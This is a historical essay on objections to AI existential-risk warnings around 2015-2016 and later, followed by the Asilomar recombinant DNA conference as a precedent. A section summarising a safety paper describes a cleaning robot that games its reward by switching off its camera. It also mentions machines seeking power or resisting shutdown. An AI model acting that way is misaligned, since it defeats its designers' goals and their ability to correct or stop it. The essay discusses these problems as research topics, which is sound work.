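While OpenAI's founders were acting on their fear of superintelligence, many AI researchers thought the fear was premature, and some thought it would do harm. Critics argued that the danger was too remote to work on, that the people raising the alarm were not experts, that alarm would lead to bad laws or loss of funding for the field, and that it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing.

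Researchers raised some of these objections in February 2016, when Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Vincent Conitzer (2016) recalls colleagues complaining on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, drew supportive laughs when he pointed out that the talk had contained no data, though he admitted the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Etzioni and Dietterich had both signed FLI's open letter a year earlier, and Dietterich held one of its grants.

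Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who also had an FLI grant, attributes the reaction to the field's history. Early AI researchers promised far more than they could deliver, and they lost funding and respect when their methods failed outside small test problems. This happened more than once, in periods researchers call "AI winters". The people who stayed learned to work on narrow problems with measurable results, and some stopped calling their work AI. To them, talk of an intelligence explosion sounded like the hype that had brought on the winters. They were also tired of seeing the Terminator beside so many news stories about AI.

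### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had been on AAAI's 2009 panel and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case that the danger was too remote. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub reposted on 27 February 2015, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said it might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

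He pointed to machine translation programs, which had processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Etzioni had similar evidence. According to Inverse, his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam, and none of the thousands of teams that entered scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

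Supporters answered that they had never said the danger was close. Russell and Tegmark, writing for the Future of Life Institute in December 2015, repeated that the research itself might take decades. Supporters also thought "turning evil" was the wrong worry. Muehlhauser had written for the World Economic Forum a year earlier that the danger was a side effect of a machine pursuing some other goal, not a sudden wish to kill everyone. Ng was arguing partly against the newspapers' version of the warning.

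The Mars comparison also has a weakness. Overpopulation builds up slowly, so colonists would have generations to notice it, whereas Bostrom feared a change too fast for people to correct. But Ng's remark about productive work was a serious objection, because starting decades early does little good if nobody knows what to work on.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the Phoenix audience that the debate over AI was as if scientists had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by discussing only how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point but said it also supported concern about AI, since there must be risks that nobody had yet thought of. He also noted that most AI researchers had dismissed deep learning shortly before it began to produce impressive results, which was a reason to doubt their forecasts.

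### The Luddite Award

In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that had already described people worried about AI as Luddites, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". ITIF (2016) reported that they had received 27% of the votes in a month-long public poll. The nine other nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that limited automatic licence plate readers.

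ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and it was hard to think of anyone who invested more in AI than Musk. He complained that doomsday scenarios frightened the public and policymakers, and so were likely to "erode support for more research, development, and adoption".

Russell and Tegmark had replied to the nomination in December. They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified. One of their examples was the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, most of which it never received. They thought accidents threatened funding more than warnings did. A failure like the "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in the American stock market in 2010 that automated trading made worse, could damage public confidence in AI far more than a speech by Musk.

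They were right about funding. Investment in AI kept growing, and neither the White House report nor the British parliamentary inquiry of October 2016 proposed new controls on AI research. University researchers had a more specific worry, because their grants came from a limited public budget. During the Phoenix conference, a speaker at another scientific meeting called for 10% of AI research funding to go to studying AI's effects on society. Conitzer observed that the proposal was unlikely to make AI researchers "look more kindly" on people raising the concerns.

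### Two surveys and a quarrel

The writer Ramez Naam made the objection about expertise in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He noted that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted some who disagreed with them, including Etzioni. In response, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed prominent AI researchers who had also made strong statements about the risk. This refuted the idea that only outsiders were worried, but each side could choose its own names, so neither list showed what most researchers thought.

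In 2012 and 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people, which they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would eventually exist, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

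| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
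| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and they were much more worried than the other two groups. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". To see whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. Their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected such machines later, but three people are far too few to settle the matter.

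The figures for the 100 most-cited authors are therefore more useful than the total, though they come from only 29 people. The 8% is also conditional on the machines existing, so someone who was almost sure that nobody would ever build them could still have answered 8%, or 50%.

Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

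| When the fellows expected superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Never | 25% |
| After more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| After 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| Within 10 years | None |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and the article's headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

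Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. They said he had assumed that anyone who expected it after 25 years was not worried about it. Russell was worried, and he had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. Dafoe and Russell said that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the worst risks of climate change. They also pointed out that the headline could have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

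The two surveys roughly agree on timing. The most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and even odds of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Most people with those beliefs would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Etzioni had the better sample, because his respondents had no particular connection to Bostrom, but his question could not support his conclusion. Dafoe and Russell slightly overstated the opposing case. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's top researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but this could be as few as 15 people.

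In a response in November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but defended his own data and said that time would tell.

Katja Grace and colleagues addressed the disagreement more directly in a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. They asked how valuable it was to work now on the problem of machines with badly chosen goals, compared with other problems in the field. According to Slate Star Codex, 63% said it was less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable, and about 8% said more valuable. Many of the same researchers still thought the basic argument for the risk was sound but, like Ng, mostly doubted that much could be done about it yet.

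This division is much older than Bostrom's book. Müller and Bostrom cite the AI researcher Donald Michie's 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

### From extinction to engineering

Supporters had been trying to identify research that sceptics could work on since at least January 2015, when Russell and colleagues used a misbehaving vacuum cleaner to illustrate their research priorities. Around the same time, Tegmark wrote on Edge that there was a great deal of "concrete research that needs to be done right now", though he also asked in the same piece whether an intelligence explosion would leave people far behind.

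In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligence, citing Bostrom's book. They agreed with some critics that this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They proposed to discuss accidents instead, meaning unintended harm caused by badly designed machine learning systems, and illustrated five kinds with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

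| Problem | What can go wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing what its designers wanted | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check its decisions often enough | Throws away a phone because it can rarely ask whose it is |
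| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error causes damage | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The vase example shows why these are research problems and not just careless mistakes. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that a robot might break. If the designer instead penalises any change to the room, the robot will try to stop other people from changing it too. A better rule might be to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

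The designer could also penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure called "empowerment", which is roughly how much information an agent's possible actions carry about what will happen next. But empowerment measures how precisely the agent can control its surroundings, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment might even lead the robot to break the vase at once, to remove the option of breaking it later.

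*Concrete Problems* includes two of Bostrom's worries, that machines might seek power and that they might resist being switched off. It turns the first into a technical question about how to limit a robot's influence, and addresses the second in part of one sentence about keeping people able to shut an agent down. An engineer could work on either problem without having an opinion about whether AI could end the world.

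"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gained credibility from where its authors worked. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. None listed FHI or MIRI as an employer. A student who wanted to study reward hacking could now show a supervisor a Google paper that used a cleaning robot as its example, proposed experiments and cited ordinary machine learning research. Amodei and Christiano were not entirely new to the subject, though, since both advised Open Philanthropy.

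*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a "landmark", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses its five problems to organise the subject. It is harder to say how many people it brought into AI safety, because the open letter and the first grants had already made the subject more respectable, and companies were hiring safety researchers before June 2016.

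The engineering approach also had limits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies three of the original paper's problems to real systems and finds that the framework does not adequately cover important features of those cases. The original paper's example of a fictional office robot leaves out customers, employers and regulators. Some of those who adopted the engineering language also still worried about extinction. In 2023 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, signed the Statement on AI Risk.

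### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

In the same month that *Concrete Problems* appeared, Kate Crawford of Microsoft objected to the warnings for a different reason, because she thought AI was already dangerous. In the New York Times essay *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, she wrote that warnings by people like Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to "a multitude of conferences". She called this a distraction from sexism, racism and other discrimination in algorithms that companies and courts were using.

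Crawford and Calo made a fuller case that October in a Nature article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Crawford and Calo, who had helped organise the White House workshops on AI, said there were no agreed methods for studying the lasting effects of such systems on people. They asked governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on studying these effects.

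Another of Crawford and Calo's examples suggests that the two camps had more in common than the argument implied. Researchers had trained a program to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always put these patients straight into intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. Amodei and colleagues would have recognised this as an accident caused by training on unrepresentative data. Crawford and Calo cared more about the hospital rules and insurance policies that had shaped the data, which an engineer might never think to examine.

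Their complaint became more common after ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

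Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings make ordinary people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants saw no headlines. The others each saw five headlines with opening paragraphs on a single topic, which was either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

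The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result in the second experiment did favour the critics. People who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. Its margin of error runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a real fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

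This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people forget about discrimination. But participants answered just after reading, and even those who saw no headlines had lived through more than a year of publicity about AI and extinction. Crawford and Calo were also mainly concerned about researchers and funders. A person can worry more about two things at once, but a foundation cannot give the same $10 million to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

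Some evidence from the period bears on these objections, and it mostly goes against the critics. Without his fear of superintelligence, Musk probably would not have spent his $10 million on studying discrimination instead. Some of the money also went to nearer problems. Conitzer, for instance, used his grant to study how machines should make ethical decisions, such as when a self-driving car cannot avoid hurting someone. The British committee of 2016 worried mostly about bias, and the White House thought fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

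The critics have a better case about 2023, when Britain held a summit and set up an institute that concentrated on the most powerful systems. Ministers have limited time, and they clearly shifted some of it to catastrophic risks. But whether present harms got less attention as a result depends on what officials would otherwise have done, and British ministers had not been planning strict rules on algorithmic discrimination before they took an interest in catastrophic risks.

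### The opposition in 2025 and 2026

Groups that share ITIF's fear of regulation now have far more money to spend. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million for American elections. It supports candidates who want light national rules for AI and opposes those who favour strict state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill to require safety plans from the largest AI developers. Brockman helped fund the group, although he had warned his colleagues in 2018 that it would not matter who won if everyone died. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

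In 2015 the objectors were mostly researchers who feared losing grants or respect. The investors behind Leading the Future stand to lose a lot of money if governments slow the industry. That is a reason to check their claims about the cost of regulation carefully, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong, and a badly written law could do harm.

Researchers remain divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun signed both of FLI's 2015 letters. The critics who emphasise present harms also remain active. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide social, economic and environmental damage that researchers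 have already documented.

The objection that the danger was remote has held up worst. In 2019 a program from Etzioni's institute answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on the eighth-grade science exam that every team had failed a few years before. Machine translation, Ng's example of how far AI had to go, is now fluent. The best systems of 2026 are still deep networks, as Baidu's were in 2015, but companies train them with far more data and computing power. In July 2026 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to prepare for AI that automates AI research, the process Good described in 1965.

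Most of the fellows in Etzioni's poll could still be right, since they answered "more than 25 years" in 2016, which means after 2041. But very few people who work on AI would now compare worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni later suggested watching for signs that advanced AI was near. A commenter on *New article from Oren Etzioni* replied that if advanced AI would come soon after those signs, people should start worrying well before the signs appeared.

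## Recombinant DNA: scientists who warned about their own work

Critics of the AI warnings often pointed out that Hawking and Musk did not build AI systems. The molecular biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in the early 1970s were doing the research themselves. They had just learned to make it by joining DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that it might create new diseases. They postponed some experiments, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to write safety rules, and had resumed work under official guidelines by mid-1976. The feared diseases never appeared. Many people have since treated the meeting as a model, including FLI, which chose the same site to draw up its AI principles in 2017.

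### From one experiment to a moratorium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg in alarm. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but after discussing it with friends and colleagues he dropped the experiment a few months later. He gave up fairly little by doing so. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Berg went on with the experiment that really interested him, which moved genes the other way, from the bacterium into the virus, and contributed to his Nobel Prize in 1980.

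The first alarm was therefore about someone else's work, and Pollack later said that he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if the research had been his own. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes several scientists, including Pollack, who noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. In 1974 Niels Jerne, a senior European immunologist, supported Berg's call for a conference on the hazards. A few weeks later he told a magazine that his own laboratory's plan to put human genes into a bacterium would be "entirely harmless".

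In 1971 very few laboratories could have done Berg's experiment. By June 1973 it was much easier, as Herbert Boyer of the University of California explained to about 130 scientists at a Gordon conference, one of a series of private research meetings. Boyer used an enzyme that cuts DNA so that each piece has a "sticky end", which can join to a piece from a different organism. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes one participant as saying, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, set aside half an hour on the last morning to discuss the risks. Participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers and, by a smaller majority, to make the request public. *Science* published their letter in September.

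The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT for a day in April 1974. Some wanted to halt a wide range of experiments, and others thought any halt would infringe on scientists' freedom to choose their research. In July they published a letter, which Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen also signed, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. They advised only caution about inserting animal DNA, which covered a much larger share of the research people wanted to do. Grace reports that they kept the list short partly so other scientists would accept it.

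The scientists who called for the moratorium had no real precedent. The nearest was a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing nuclear research that might help Germany build a bomb, but those physicists continued their experiments. Nobody enforced the American moratorium, yet everyone seems to have observed it. One company that sold the cutting enzymes even told customers, in an enclosed notice, that they must not use them for the experiments covered by the moratorium. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people, the Medical Research Council went further and effectively banned the work.

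### Matching the precautions to the risk

The 153 people at Asilomar in February 1975 included 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The journalists had promised to stay until the end and file nothing before then. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that July, remembered the meeting as "both exciting and confusing" in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Some scientists feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the moratorium permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists appeared not to take the hazards seriously.

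Berg recalled that the debate turned when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and requiring stricter precautions for the riskier ones. People who disagreed about whether the research was safe could still agree that some experiments needed more care than others. The conference statement set out four levels of containment and identified a further group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

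| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could put droplets in the air |
| Moderate | Inserting DNA from primates, or purified pieces of viruses that do not cause cancer | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards, and weakened bacteria |
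| High | Some work with very dangerous organisms | Airlocks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |
| Postponed | Work with genes for dangerous toxins, or growing potentially harmful organisms in batches of ten litres or more | None considered good enough |

Sydney Brenner, a British biologist on the organising committee, came up with the idea of the weakened bacteria. He proposed breeding strains that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do no harm. This appealed to people because it added a second barrier. If, for example, one cell in a million escaped and one escaped cell in a million could survive, only about one in a trillion would do both. This estimate holds only if the two barriers are independent and as strong as people think. The strain of *E. coli* that scientists later developed turned out to be hardier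 than they had believed.

Nobody had measured most of the risks, so the scientists used rules of thumb based on educated guesses. They assumed, for example, that a recombinant organism was at least as dangerous as its most dangerous ingredient. They also treated DNA from mammals closely related to humans as riskier, because viruses move more easily between related species.

On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how scientists and universities might have to pay damages if their experiments hurt anyone. Grace found that the talk frightened the audience and made them more eager to reach an agreement the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not think the participants would reach a consensus. Brenner called for votes anyway, and the participants approved the statement overwhelmingly.

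NIH, which paid for most of this research in the United States, then had to turn a short statement into detailed rules. Its advisory committee's 1975 draft was looser than the Asilomar recommendations. Berg and many others objected, and the committee tightened it that December. Fredrickson also took comments from a second panel, which included students, ethicists and a judge, and invited groups such as the Sierra Club to take part. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976.

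NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could refuse to fund people who broke the guidelines, so almost every academic biologist in the field had to follow them. Companies did not need NIH's money, but Grace reports that they complied anyway, often more strictly than universities, because they had strong incentives to and could spend more on safety. The Carter administration added another incentive by having the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve recombinant DNA products only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

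Funding cannot be the whole explanation, since American scientists had also kept to the moratorium when nobody was enforcing it. The field was small, and defying a request from so many of its leaders would have been awkward. The pause they requested was also of uncertain but probably modest length, and most research could continue.

### The citizens of Cambridge

NIH's guidelines did not satisfy everyone who lived near a laboratory. In February 1976 Harvard put a notice in the classified section of the *Cambridge Chronicle* about renovating a building for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids", without mentioning recombinant DNA. The laboratory would be built to P3, the second-highest of NIH's four levels of physical containment. Hardly anyone came to the public meeting. But several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a local newspaper reported the quarrel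 under the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes what happened after the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read the story.

Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem, but he was also sincerely worried about the laboratory. His voters lived close to factories and were used to other people deciding what went on in them, and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease he caught at work. At the hearings he asked whether the experiments would be safer in a maximum-security laboratory far from any city. The left-wing group Science for the People, whose open letter to the Asilomar participants had called for public involvement, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

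The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA work and set up a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic who later wrote a history of the controversy. The board heard evidence rather like a jury and reported in January 1977. It accepted the NIH rules and added some of its own, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers, but did not recommend a ban. The council also prohibited research that needed the highest level of containment. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the residents treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside their task.

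This outcome was moderate, but the scientists found it restrictive. David Baltimore of MIT, an organiser of the 1975 conference, complained that the city forbade research NIH would have allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or in other states until their new laboratory was ready.

Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research during the same period, but none passed. Peterson attributes this partly to disagreements in Congress and partly to lobbying by scientists who wanted NIH to stay in charge. Berg also said the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. The scientists at Asilomar had largely succeeded in avoiding national regulation, but they had not anticipated intervention by a city with powers over public health.

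### The scientists who changed their minds

Some of the people who had asked for caution were turning against it. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but opposed any regulation by the time he reached Asilomar. He voted against the organisers' statement, as did Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Jerne had agreed to help organise the conference but never took part. He later said he had been ill, but a colleague remembered him saying that "the whole damn thing was wrong".

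Boyer and Cohen had both signed the 1974 letter too, and were bitter about what it led to. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare". Cohen described an "almost religious fervor" and said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. If he was right, the large majority for the final statement is poor evidence of what the participants thought. The organisers' behaviour gives his complaint some support. They had the authority to write their own report whatever the others wanted, and they edited the statement after the vote. Krimsky also found that they declined to publish a working group's minority view at length, and he thought they did so to avoid an impression of disagreement.

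Cohen and Boyer also had an interest in letting the work continue. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Clark, 2025) reports that they applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, the same year they signed the letter. Their account of the meeting may still be true, and they and Watson judged the danger more accurately than the people who were most afraid. Scientists still disagree about whether anyone could have known in 1975 how great the danger was.

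### How the rules became looser

The Asilomar scientists had expected to relax the rules as they learned more, and had asked for experiments to find out how easily the organisms could escape and spread. Specialists reviewed the results in a series of workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true. Meanwhile, researchers made a huge number of recombinant organisms without any serious accident, and biologists learned that cells and microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time.

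The last of these findings was probably the most reassuring. If nature had been mixing DNA for billions of years, laboratory mixtures were much less novel than people had thought, whereas a few years without accidents under strict rules were weak evidence of what would happen under loose ones. NIH moved many kinds of experiments to lower levels of containment and dropped its restrictions on others. By 1995 most of the work was unregulated, and students at good high schools were doing some of it.

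Commercial interest grew at the same time. Companies hoped to use modified bacteria to make medicines such as insulin, and by 1980 news coverage was shifting from disasters to cures. The influence of these changes is hard to separate from that of the scientific evidence, since both favored looser rules. The evidence came at a convenient time for people who wanted such rules, but it has held up well for several decades.

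Business had a more surprising effect in Massachusetts. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, considered several sites for an American laboratory in 1980 and chose Cambridge, which had the strictest rules. In internal documents, the company wrote that its main reason was proximity to MIT and Harvard. It added that the battle over the research "has been fought" in Cambridge, while the surrounding towns were unpredictable. Biogen also helped revive the city's ordinance, which the council had accidentally repealed, and extend it to industrial production. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building.

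Another new company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a hearing, where one of them said, "You don't have to be a Nobel Prize winner to know that accidents happen." The company gave up on Somerville, met more opposition in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. The company's chief executive recalled that Vellucci told him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you", and added that he shouldn't worry.

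By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry by making public opposition less of a threat to investors. The universities were surely a bigger attraction, and Biogen's managers said so. Still, it is hard to argue that local regulation did the lasting damage Baltimore and his colleagues had feared.

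### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out two subjects, genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. He thought the first would bring in values and politics and confuse the technical discussion. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that use. Berg later explained that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare.

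The working group on plasmids, which included the weapons campaigner Richard Novick, wrote that military use of recombinant DNA was perhaps the greatest danger and asked for an international treaty to prohibit it. The organisers left the passage out of their statement. When participants asked why, Baltimore said the meeting was split over whether the issue was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg proposed a compromise that did not mention weapons, stating only that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available.

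Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. A stronger statement from the Asilomar conference would probably not have stopped it, because the Soviet government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and carried on anyway. But the conference could have drawn attention to the problem. Baltimore thinks that publicity about artificial organisms may even have distracted people from natural ones, which he still considers more promising as weapons.

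The exclusion of human genetic engineering changed the public debate more noticeably. In the early 1970s people had argued about whether scientists should alter human nature, and just before the conference a citizen from Wisconsin wrote to Berg to ask about that. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that from about 1975 to 1977 the American argument moved to laboratory accidents, regulation and who should have a say. Those were easier questions for biologists to answer. Berg and Baltimore both believe the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and they are probably right that this made agreement possible. Krimsky complained that the agreement covered only the experiments the participants wanted to do and did not address commercial or other misuse.

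### Asilomar as a test case for AI safety

MIRI published Grace's study in July 2015, six months after the Puerto Rico conference. Grace wanted to know whether anyone had ever dealt successfully with a problem that looked as unpromising as AI safety. After talking with Alexander Berger of GiveWell about why such efforts seemed unlikely to work, Grace chose six features and checked whether the Asilomar case had them.

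| Feature | Did the Asilomar case have it? | Grace's comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly. The organisms were new, but disease and quarantine were not | AI risk is probably more novel |
| Low scientific concern: leading scientists are not very worried | No. Leading scientists raised the alarm, although others disagreed | AI researchers rarely lead the work on AI risk |
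| Complexity: the prediction depends on complicated reasoning | Yes. It drew on several fields and a lot of speculation | Neither is obviously simpler |
| Narrow solutions: the work is useless if the danger is not real | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety | Hard to compare, since AI safety work varies so much |
| Little feedback: people cannot learn by trial and error | Yes. Nobody can recall an escaped disease | Similar, though hard to compare |
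| Early action: people act at least 15 years ahead | No. Scientists could already do the experiments | AI safety work mostly looks much further ahead |

The case therefore gives some reason to think that people can respond to a fairly new and complicated danger without waiting for a disaster. It does not show that they can act decades early or without most of the field's leading scientists, the two hardest parts of the AI safety effort in 2015. Grace looked for earlier research that might have helped prepare for Asilomar and found hardly any aimed at recombinant DNA. Easy gene splicing had surprised almost everyone.

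It is also hard to credit the meeting with preventing a danger that turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace considers what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose a harmful organism escapes about once a month, and careful procedures halve the rate. If the organism gives people stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches. If it destroys civilisation, they delay the end by only a month on average. The Asilomar rules would have worked quite well against the first kind of problem, but nobody knows whether they reduced escapes enough to matter for the second.

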